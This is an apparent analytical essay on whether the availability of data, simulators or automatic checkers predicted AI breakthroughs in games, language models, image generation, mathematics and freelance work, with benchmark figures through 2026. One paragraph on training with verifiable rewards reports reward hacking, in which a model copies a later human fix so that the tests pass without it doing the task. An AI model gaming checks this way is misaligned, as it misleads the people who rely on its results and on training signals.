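|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
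| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Most of the gain from self-play came only when training kept pulling the program back towards human play. DeepMind's explanation in *AlphaStar* (2019) is that the program has up to 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before learning whether it won. A program that has learned to fight on the ground does worse at first if it tries building aircraft, so it stops trying before discovering how to use them. DeepMind saw "almost no chance" of finding good strategies without prior knowledge. The test with no human games was short and used a simplified game, so it doesn't rule out success with far more computing.

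StarCraft also exposed a weakness in self-play. Strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, so a program that only plays its latest copy can cycle between strategies and lose its ability to beat earlier versions. In the same simplified setup, plain self-play produced a strong player, but its win rate against its toughest past opponent averaged 46%. Mixing in games against past versions raised this to 71%. The full system added a "league" of exploiters, programs trained to find the main players' weaknesses.

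OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 beat professionals in 2019 without copying human games, but its designers wrote detailed rewards by hand, restricted the choice of characters and hard-coded some behaviour. Here too, human knowledge helped the program past the stage where random play teaches it nothing.

### What self-play needs

Self-play needs exact rules, and a phone call with an angry customer doesn't have them. Either person can say anything, and no program can compute exactly how the customer will react.

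Learning without a dataset also requires fast simulation. Two people playing one game of Go an hour, day and night, would need about 560 years to play the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run. Drug development doesn't meet this requirement because nobody can simulate a patient accurately enough to replace a trial.

Novel writing doesn't meet the requirement for a clear winner. A program could write two versions of a chapter and have a second program choose between them, but the first would then learn to write whatever the second tends to choose, which may not be the same as writing well.

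The last requirement is an opponent that improves in step with the player. When two beginners play each other, one of them wins, so even random play produces useful feedback, and the opposition gets harder only as the player gets better. Theorem proving also has exact rules, a clear verdict and checking that takes little compute, but a hard theorem doesn't get easier for a beginner.

Self-play has limits too, because a program trains only on the positions that its copies reach. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a top Go program trained by self-play. He used an encircling trick that another AI had found by searching for weaknesses, and KataGo repeatedly failed to detect it.

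### Hassabis's conditions and the rule

Go meets all three conditions from Hassabis's Nobel lecture, with about 10^170 positions, a clear winner and a perfect simulator. The first condition, an enormous space of possible solutions, is more a sign that learning is useful than that it is easy, since a computer can solve a small game like noughts and crosses without learning, by trying every sequence of moves.

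His wording, "lots of data and/or an accurate and efficient simulator", makes a dataset optional where a good simulator exists. Wissner-Gross counted the Atari environment as a dataset, and a defender of the 2016 essay could count any simulator as one. Go would then have had its dataset since the 1960s, when programmers first put its rules into a computer, and the lag between dataset and breakthrough would be about half a century.

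The rule therefore fails for games if it requires labelled data, even though human games came first in Go and AlphaStar still needed them. It holds if generated data counts, because a measurable objective and a simulator were enough for Go, chess, shogi and poker. But even this version does little to predict timing. Researchers were already training Go programs through self-play in 1994, and for two decades the results were no better than amateur level. By 2017 the networks, search methods and computers had changed, while the rules and the objective were the same.

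### The 2016 entry

A game is its own benchmark, so an AI that reaches expert level on the benchmark has also reached expert level at the game. The table shows the forecast each version of the rule would have implied at the start of 2016.

| | Chess | Go | Two-player poker | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games available | Millions | 160,000 in AlphaGo's collection | Records with many cards missing | No large public collection until 2017 |
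| Simulator and objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled-data forecast | Already arrived | Yes | No | No |
| Generated-data forecast | Already arrived | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert level | 1997 | 2016 | 2016–17 | 2019, short of the very best players |
| Routine use | 1990s, for analysis | Late 2010s, for training | Late 2010s, for study | None |

The labelled-data version gets one of the three games still open in 2016 right and two wrong, and the generated-data version gets all three right. The Go forecast would have come true almost at once. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui when Wissner-Gross's essay appeared, and the paper announcing the win came out a few weeks later.

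## Language models: abilities no one had labelled data for

AlphaFold and Google's translator trained on the tasks people wanted done, and AlphaGo Zero trained on Go itself. Language models learned to summarise, translate and do sums while training to predict the next word of ordinary text. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text.

### How text supplies its own labels

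Nobody has to label text for next-word prediction, because the correct answer is the next word in the text. The sentence "The ferry to Dover leaves at noon" yields six training examples, one for each word after the first.

| Text so far | Correct next word | Model's probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | ferry | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The ferry | to | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The ferry to | Dover | 0.02 | 3.91 |
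| The ferry to Dover | leaves | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| The ferry to Dover leaves | at | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The ferry to Dover leaves at | noon | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The training objective is the average of the last column:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\ln p\,(s_n \mid \text{text before } s_n)$$

Here $s_n$ is the word to predict and *N* is the number of predictions. The average is 3.16. Researchers usually report $e^L$, called perplexity, which is about 23 here. That is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 23 equally likely words. On a standard collection of newspaper text, OpenAI's GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 in 2019, and GPT-3 had 20.5 a year later.

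Next-word prediction has an exact objective and nearly unlimited data, but hardly anyone wants the next word for its own sake. It leads to other abilities because some next words are hard to guess without them. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), which introduced GPT-2, gives examples from the model's training text. In one, a speaker who dislikes the word "perfume" says that it sounds better in French, and the next word is "parfum". A model that can translate "perfume" will predict that word better than one that can't.

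Suppose a page contains an English sentence followed by its French translation. Predicting the French words one at a time is the same task a translation system trains on with labelled pairs, so the translation objective is the next-word objective applied to part of the page. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible, at least in contexts like that page. In 2019 it was unclear whether training would produce a model anywhere near that good. In small trials, Radford and colleagues found that models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labelled examples.

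### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, collected by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. To get a summary, the researchers gave it a news article followed by "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", and had it continue the text. They scored the results with ROUGE, the usual metric, which measures the overlap in words and phrases with a summary written by a person. GPT-2 averaged 21.4, compared with 21.0 for three random sentences from the article, 31.6 for the article's first three sentences, and 32.8 for the best purpose-built system. Without the "TL;DR:" hint, GPT-2's score dropped to 15.0, so it had learned what the hint meant, even though its summaries were poor.

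It did worse at translation, scoring 5 out of 100 on the BLEU scale from English to French, slightly below replacing each word using a dictionary, and 11.5 from French to English. But the team had tried to remove every non-English page from its training data. A search found only about 10 megabytes of French left, roughly a five-hundredth of what researchers normally used to train translation systems without paired sentences. Radford and colleagues called the results far from usable.

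GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested it with no examples of a task ("zero-shot"), with one, and with as many as fit in the prompt, often between 10 and 100 ("few-shot"). The model only read the examples before answering, and its weights did not change.

| Task | No examples | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
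| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |

The best system trained on paired French and English sentences had scored 35.0 on the same test, though the GPT-3 team suspected that better systems existed. GPT-3 did badly at translating English into Romanian, where systems trained on paired sentences scored 38.5. About 93% of GPT-3's training text was English.

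Given several examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating. However, the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models' accuracy at arithmetic closely follows how often the numbers involved appear in the training text.

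### The same abilities in 2026

By 2026 the leading models could do sums like these easily. Models reached test level in summarising around 2023, when Tianyi Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise news articles and found that raters judged the best language model's summaries to be about as good as the writers'.

Translation has gone further. The WMT contest sometimes has experts mark errors in the human translation as if it were another entry. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed those contests and found that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of three in 2024. Experts marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of its passages, depending on the languages. Human translations stayed in the top group longer by the contest's broader human ratings. They were in that group for 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024, according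 to Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and for 6 of 15 in 2025.

Machine translation still fails on many difficult passages. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna et al., 2026) collected 3,456 passages in 109 languages from volunteers, who were asked for text that machines mistranslate. Each passage has rules for checking the specific mistake. One English sentence says that two new nurses share the 100-metre men's world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurse" with a feminine Czech word, although the nurses must be men. On a 911-passage subset, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37–44% and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28–36%, depending on which model did the checking. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

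Those scores are low by design, since the organisers accepted a passage only if at least eight of ten systems failed on it. The models' average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8% when they saw the checking rules before translating, but only to 13.0% when they wrote their own list of pitfalls first. Some rules nearly state the answer, but most of the failures seem to come from not noticing the pitfall.

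Readers don't always prefer translations that score well, either. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that they still prefer human translations of literature, whereas Kocmi and colleagues found literary text the easiest kind for machines to translate in the 2025 contest. The contest's English literary text came from two chapters of one amateur story.

### Pictures from captions

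Image generators learned in a similar way, from pictures that web authors had already captioned. Most of the leading systems of 2022 used a method called diffusion. The training program takes a picture, mixes in random noise, and has a network guess the noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. The objective is the squared error of the guess:

$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

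Here *ε* is the noise the program added, $x_t$ is the noisy picture, *t* is how much noise it contains, *c* is the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and a caption and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise.

The best-known public dataset, LAION-5B, appeared in 2022. LAION, a German non-profit, collected 5.85 billion links to images from an archive of the web, along with the descriptions that web pages include for blind readers and for browsers that can't load the picture. It used an OpenAI model to discard pairs whose image and text didn't match. Stable Diffusion, released that August, was trained on parts of LAION-5B.

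LAION-5B, however, followed a breakthrough rather than setting one off. OpenAI had shown its image generator DALL-E in January 2021, trained on a private collection of 250 million captioned images, and LAION's volunteers set out to build a comparable public dataset.

The objective is exact, but it doesn't measure whether a picture is any good. The usual metric, Fréchet inception distance, compares the overall statistics of a large batch of generated pictures with those of real ones, so it can't score a single picture. It can also mislead. In 2023 Stability AI reported that its new model, SDXL, did worse on this metric than the company's older models, although people clearly preferred SDXL's pictures. Public leaderboards now mostly rank generators by showing visitors two pictures and asking which is better.

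At the start of 2016, the best system for drawing pictures from captions, built at the University of Toronto, produced blurry images 32 pixels across. A little over six years later, a picture made with the generator Midjourney won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair. OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025 and reported that 130 million users had made more than 700 million pictures in the first week.

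### Strict and loose readings of "data available"

Whether all this breaks the rule depends on what it means for a task to have data.

On a strict reading of the rule, a task has data only if someone has collected labelled examples of it. In 2016, drawing pictures from descriptions had only small labelled datasets and no settled metric. Holding an open-ended conversation and drafting a letter to a landlord had neither a suitable dataset nor a metric. A forecaster who read the rule strictly would have predicted that AI would master none of these tasks. AI can now do all three, so they count as misses for the rule.

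Translation and summarising are weaker counterexamples than they seem. Both had datasets and metrics in 2016. For summarising, there were hundreds of thousands of news articles with bullet-point highlights. A forecaster who relied strictly on datasets and metrics would therefore have correctly predicted that AI would master both tasks, even though the models that eventually did so hardly used those datasets.

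Assistants such as ChatGPT did use some labelled data. For InstructGPT, an early version of the approach, OpenAI hired about 40 people to write good replies to some 13,000 prompts and to rank the model's own replies from best to worst. Raters preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. But nobody had such a dataset in 2016, and OpenAI's covered many kinds of request with relatively few examples of each. It mostly taught the model to respond to requests using what it had already learned.

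On the loose reading, a task has data if relevant text or pictures existed anywhere. There is good evidence that translation had such data. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found more than 30 million translated pairs, in effect labelled examples, in the unlabelled training text of Google's PaLM. It detected pairs in only 0.34% of passages, but found thousands for each of the 44 languages it checked. Removing the detected pairs lowered the scores of a model with 1 billion weights on translation from major languages into English by 7.4 BLEU points with no examples in the prompt and by 5.9 with five. A model with 8 billion weights lost 2 to 3 points.

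In 2016 the web already had text about almost everything, including how to remove an appendix. A forecaster who counted any relevant text as data would have predicted success on nearly every task, with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate both close to 100%.

The loose reading would be usable if the hidden examples of a task could be counted. Briakou and colleagues found that, in PaLM's training text, the number of translated pairs in a language had a correlation of 0.94 with the amount of ordinary text in that language. Someone could therefore have estimated the hidden translation data for Ukrainian or Tamil by measuring how much text there was in each language. Most other tasks have no comparable shortcut, and even the translation figure required access to PaLM's training text, which outsiders didn't have.

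### Records of a task and writing about it

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce systems that are superhuman at everything, because AI companies lack the data their systems would need to practise most things. The essay distinguishes text that records a task being done from text that only describes the task or gives advice about it. For most jobs the web has the second kind, and Reed compares training on it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

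Programming is Reed's clearest case. Programs are text, and the website GitHub already held millions of projects in 2016, often with a history of every change. A forecaster looking for records would have correctly predicted that AI would learn to program, though automatic checking also contributed a lot.

His second example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Reed reports that Anthropic's Claude writes well about the game but doesn't play it very well, which he attributes to training that rewarded advice that looks good, not strategies that win. This is one player's impression, and Dominion is a less clear case than Reed allows. Some game records did exist, because an online Dominion server published its logs in the early 2010s and fans compiled statistics from them. The game also has exact rules, so a purpose-built program could learn it through self-play. The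 example does suggest that reading articles about a game is a poor substitute for playing it.

The third task is closing a Series B, the stage at which a young company raises money to expand. Founders and investors negotiate the deal in meetings and private messages that never reach the web. US companies must file a public form giving the amount raised, but it doesn't show how investors were persuaded. A forecaster going by the available data would have predicted that AI would not master this task, and no AI has raised such a round on its own. Models do draft the written parts of the job, the pitch documents and emails.

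Reed's distinction is a better rule than the loose reading because it excludes some things in advance. But it leaves open whether finished products count, since a painting records the result but not the brushstrokes, and a novel leaves out the discarded drafts. Finished products have to count if image generation is to be a success for the distinction. Either way, GPT-3's rotated letters are a small miss, since web pages rarely contain that puzzle and the model picked it up from examples in the prompt.

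### The 2016 entry

| Task | Strict reading | Reed's distinction | Loose reading | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test level, about 2023 |
| Conversation and everyday drafting | No | Yes | Yes | Routine use from 2022 |
| Pictures from a description | No | Yes, if products count | Yes | Routine use from 2022 |
| Winning at Dominion, by a language model | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Not reached |
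| Closing a funding round | No | No | Yes | Not reached |

Reed's distinction fits the results best, but the essay dates from May 2026, when the answers were known, and the two failures are Reed's own examples. A fair test would require sorting a long list of tasks before finding out which ones AI can do.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Even a forecaster looking at the right data would have needed some idea of when an ability would appear, and early results suggested that this was hard to predict. GPT-3 came in eight sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem right less than 10% of the time. The largest got 80% of three-digit additions right, which nobody would have expected from the smaller models' results alone.

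Jason Wei, who later proposed the "law" about easily checked tasks, collected dozens of such cases with colleagues in 2022. They called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones don't, so extending the trend from small models would not predict it.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly come from the scoring. If the answer to a sum has four digits and the model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, the chance of a completely correct answer is $p^4$.

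| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then jumps. When the Stanford team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the improvement with size became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. A small test adds to the effect, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a hundred questions.

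Wei answered that people often want exactly what the all-or-nothing metric measures, since an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. Both sides can be right, because usefulness can jump while the underlying skill improves gradually. A forecaster who tracks the gradual measure gets a warning before the jump.

But finding the right gradual measure is hard. In the Last Translation Benchmark, Zouhar and colleagues also had language models grade the translations the usual way, without a list of pitfalls. These judges gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations between 72 and 95 out of 100, and most rated them above the human translations. A forecaster watching that score would have thought the model had almost mastered translation, when it was failing more than half of the specific checks.

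Later work partly supports Wei. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models of different sizes and found that performance on a task depended on the next-word loss, whatever the model's size. On some tasks scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose, even with a metric that gives partial credit. Next-word loss is easy to forecast because it falls along a power law as computing grows, a pattern that held through GPT-3, but the threshold for a new task is not known in advance.

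In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley found a partial way to predict which abilities larger models will have. They gave small models extra training on examples of a task and measured how much earlier the ability appeared. From that shift, they could in some cases predict whether a model not yet trained, with up to four times the computing, would have the ability. The method needs labelled examples of the task, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

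## Mathematics and programming: answers a computer can check

Next-word training rewards a language model for a plausible answer, whether or not the answer is right. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right by comparing it with an answer key or by running the code. According to the checking version of the rule, AI should master these tasks first. Wei made a forecast based on this version in 2025, before most of the results came in.

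### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three

Wei published "verifier's law" in July 2025. He argued that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable, and the table applies them to two invented tasks. One is to write a program that finds double bookings in a hotel's calendar, with 200 test calendars whose correct outputs are already known. The other is to write an essay on whether a city should ban cars from its centre.

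| Property | Double-booking program | Essay on banning cars |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | No, careful readers disagree |
| Fast: checking a solution takes seconds | Yes | No, marking takes minutes and fact-checking can take hours |
| Scalable: the checker can handle many solutions at once | Yes | Only with many markers |
| Low noise: the verdict closely follows the quality | Mostly, though clumsy code can pass | No, two markers often give different grades |
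| Continuous reward: the checker can rank solutions to one problem | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Roughly, by marks out of 100 |

The program is easy to check partly because someone prepared the tests in advance. Wei points out that such preparation, done once, makes every later check take little effort. Preparation helps less with the essay, because a list of correct facts wouldn't show whether its argument is good.

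Karpathy's version, from November 2025, is about the environment where AI practises. As quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it says the environment must be resettable, so that AI can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. A negotiation with a real customer cannot be reset, because the customer remembers the last attempt. Karpathy does not require the reward to rank solutions to a single problem. In a longer extract that MarketNews reposted, he adds that AI can still learn a task nobody can check, but only by generalising from other tasks or by weaker means such as imitation.

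### Reinforcement learning with a checker

In a review, Karpathy called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the main new training stage of 2025. An early and well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The method has five steps.

1. The training program picks a problem with a known answer, and the model writes 16 solutions. They differ because the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities.
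2. A checker compares each final answer with the key or, for a coding problem, runs the solution on tests. In the simplest case, a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
3. The training program works out how much better or worse each solution did than the average of the 16.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the words of above-average solutions more likely and the words of below-average ones less likely, with a penalty for changing the model too much at once.
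5. It moves on to other problems and repeats the process many times.

The score in step 3 is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for solution *i*, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and *σ* is the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.433, so each correct solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

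DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero this way, without worked solutions to copy. On the 2024 AIME, an American school contest of 30 questions with whole-number answers, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions grew longer, and it began checking its own steps for mistakes. The released model, which also learned from some written examples, scored 79.8%.

DeepSeek put the cost of this extra training at about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model. The base model had already learned enough from text to get some answers right. Otherwise, there would have been no successes to reinforce.

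Companies now pay for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for a model. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the firms that supply them, and report that buyers often want a model to succeed at a new task at least 2–3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a model has a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts and a 73% chance in 64. Buyers may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

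The interviewees' biggest worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might copy a programmer's fix from the project's later history. The tests then pass, and training reinforces the cheating. Legitimate solutions can also differ in ways that tests don't measure, such as how easy the code will be to change later.

### How Lean checks a proof

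An answer key works only for questions that somebody has already answered. For a new theorem, the computer has to check the proof, and most AI mathematics uses a programming language called Lean to do this.

Lean treats a statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if its type matches the theorem's statement.

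Lean defines addition of whole numbers by two rules: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + (*m* + 1) is (*n* + *m*) + 1. The first rule makes *n* + 0 = *n* true by definition, but 0 + *n* = *n* needs a proof. The first rule covers the case where *n* is 0. Now suppose 0 + *n* = *n* for some *n*. By the second rule, 0 + (*n* + 1) is (0 + *n*) + 1, and replacing 0 + *n* with *n* gives *n* + 1. Lean's kernel checks that each replacement fits its rule exactly, and it would reject a proof that used the assumption for a different number.

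The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a theorem can be reliable even when the model that proved it is not. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Subtraction of whole numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0, and a careless translation can make a hard problem easy. People still have to read the statement, though this is usually much quicker than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's 2026 results has a 199-page proof and a nine-line formal statement.

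### Wei's forecast against the results of 2026

In July 2025 Wei predicted that AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. His example was finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. A computer can instantly check a proposed packing and rank it by the size of the outer hexagon. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score best, had already improved the record that May, reducing the outer hexagon's side from 3.943 to 3.931. Nobody knows whether 3.931 is the minimum. Comparing the sizes of two packings shows which is better, but showing that no better one exists takes a proof, so it isn't clear when such a problem counts as solved.

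AI improved very quickly on problems with a definite answer. FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics questions whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest set. The best system scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer collection of unsolved problems.

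By then AI was already solving open problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published that September, announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years.

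In October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced a much larger batch. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 open problems, of which 63% were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. One result shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Another rules out part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the spacing of prime numbers, could have been false. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the hypothesis itself on 20 November.

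djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, usually the easiest results to check, made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300.

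Most of these successes go beyond what Wei forecast, because the problems lacked the fifth property, a score that rises as attempts improve. A failed proof of the Riemann hypothesis scores zero, whether it is one step short or hopeless. Some open problems, including this one, do have a natural scale. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a certain function, and mathematicians can measure progress by how much of a strip between 0 and 1 is known to contain none. OpenAI's October result excluded everything above 7/8 and, by symmetry, everything below 1/8. But until then nobody had excluded more than a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges, so a system working on the problem would have had almost no small improvements to learn from.

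Wei noted that most benchmarks lack the fifth property too, but that averaging right-or-wrong results over many examples gives a graded score. That averaging probably explains the proofs better than any reward on the problems themselves. A model can train on thousands of problems of increasing difficulty, then try a famous one without having earned a reward on it. OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance result as general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics. If the proofs came from training on many other problems, the graded reward has to exist across those problems, not within the one someone wants solved.

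The second property, a check that takes seconds, was also often missing during the search. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that another model took 17 more to write it in Lean and verify it. Until then, the agents had to judge a long written argument without Lean's kernel. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly newsletter, reported in November that AI's ability to translate written proofs in this way was changing mathematics. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also used written proofs, graded by people, to reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

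A forecaster who insisted on all five properties would therefore have missed nearly all the famous problems solved in 2026. The broader law, which requires only that a task be solvable and easy to verify, would have covered them, at least once Lean versions of the proofs existed. But it would also have covered thousands of problems that are still open. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, produced results on 372 (9%), and fully solved about 6%. Three of the proofs had been withdrawn by 10 October and 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

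Most announcements give no such figures. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, each of which cost less than $2,000 to solve. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, remarked that there was no news of how many problems had cost as much without being solved. Failures are also hard to count against Wei's prediction, because he wrote "solvable" and an unsolved problem might have no solution. The "next few years" he specified haven't passed yet either.

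### Abundant text and deliberate spending

Mathematics and programming both have an unusually large amount of relevant text, as well as answers that are easy to check. Reed's distinction between records of a task and writing about it already pointed to programming, and it points to mathematics too, because mathematicians publish papers, textbooks and full solutions to old contest problems. A forecaster could therefore have picked both fields without considering verification.

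AI companies also chose to spend money on mathematics and programming. According to Barber and Denain, labs started with these two fields when they began training on graded tasks. Mathematics was a cheap place to start because a task needs only a question and its answer. Office work may need a working copy of a program such as Slack, for which one interviewee mentioned prices around $300,000. Typical tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a single year.

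The spending is partly a result of easy checking, so the two explanations overlap. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, one of OpenAI's Olympiad researchers said that mathematics is a good testing ground because people can agree whether a proof is correct. The team hoped its methods would carry over to other fields. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed was less hopeful, saying that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities.

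Games help separate the explanations. AlphaGo Zero succeeded without any human text, so text isn't always necessary. Reed's Dominion example suggests that exact rules don't help a model with no training in the game.

Human attention matters too. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) looks at why so many of AI's early successes came from Erdős's list. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had put the problems on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each ambiguous one, which gave AI systems well-defined targets. The website also drew people to the problems. According to Quanta, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, or five or six a month, although some of the solutions were older ones that somebody had rediscovered or confirmed.

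### Freelance projects that people judge

If AI improved only at what a computer can check, it should have stayed poor at work that needs human judgement. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the job site Upwork, including animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. The professionals reported that the projects took 29 hours and cost $633 on average. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

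The researchers tried detailed rubrics but stopped using them as the basis for judging, because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They also found that automatic graders couldn't handle such a variety of files. A human check took 11 minutes on average, so these projects fail Wei's tests of speed and scale.

The human judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of low noise because nearly all of the AI work was bad when the researchers measured agreement. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets more complex.

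In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The top score was still only 4% in February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A better test set-up accounts for little of this. The first agents had an hour per project and little suitable software, but Brand and Burnham report that the organisers had fixed much of that before they tested a model that scored 4%. The models are also unlikely to have trained on the answers, because the organisers keep 230 of the projects private.

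One remaining explanation is transfer, since a model that has learned to plan long programming jobs, use tools and fix its own mistakes can apply the same skills to producing an animation. Another is better grading. Labs now train on office tasks, and some of their graders are language models that mark work against a rubric. Mazeika and colleagues' experience suggests such graders miss a lot, but a rough grader may be good enough to train a model to avoid its worst mistakes.

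The 2025 failures suggest that both explanations could be partly right. Judges found corrupted files in 17.6% of the AI work and incomplete work in 35.7%, including an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A computer can check whether a file opens and how long a video lasts. Poor quality, which affected 45.6%, is mostly a matter of taste and skill. Training on tasks a computer can check could therefore have removed many of the early failures, even though nobody can automatically check a whole project. It is unclear how much of the rise came from such training, because labs don't publish their training tasks.

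On two other benchmarks of paid work, AI scored lower on the one that is easier to check, the opposite of what the law predicts. In February 2026 the top score was 74% on GDPval, where experts compare AI's work with a professional's, and 30% on APEX-Agents, where an AI judge checks facts against a rubric. This is weak evidence against the law, because the APEX-Agents tasks were deliberately made hard for models.

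Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, while scores on the freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13. Verifiable work improved faster, but the gap was much smaller than a strict reading of the law would have led a forecaster to expect in October 2025. If labs keep inventing graders for new kinds of work, the law may hold up better, but it will be less useful for prediction because forecasters will have to guess which graders will be built next.

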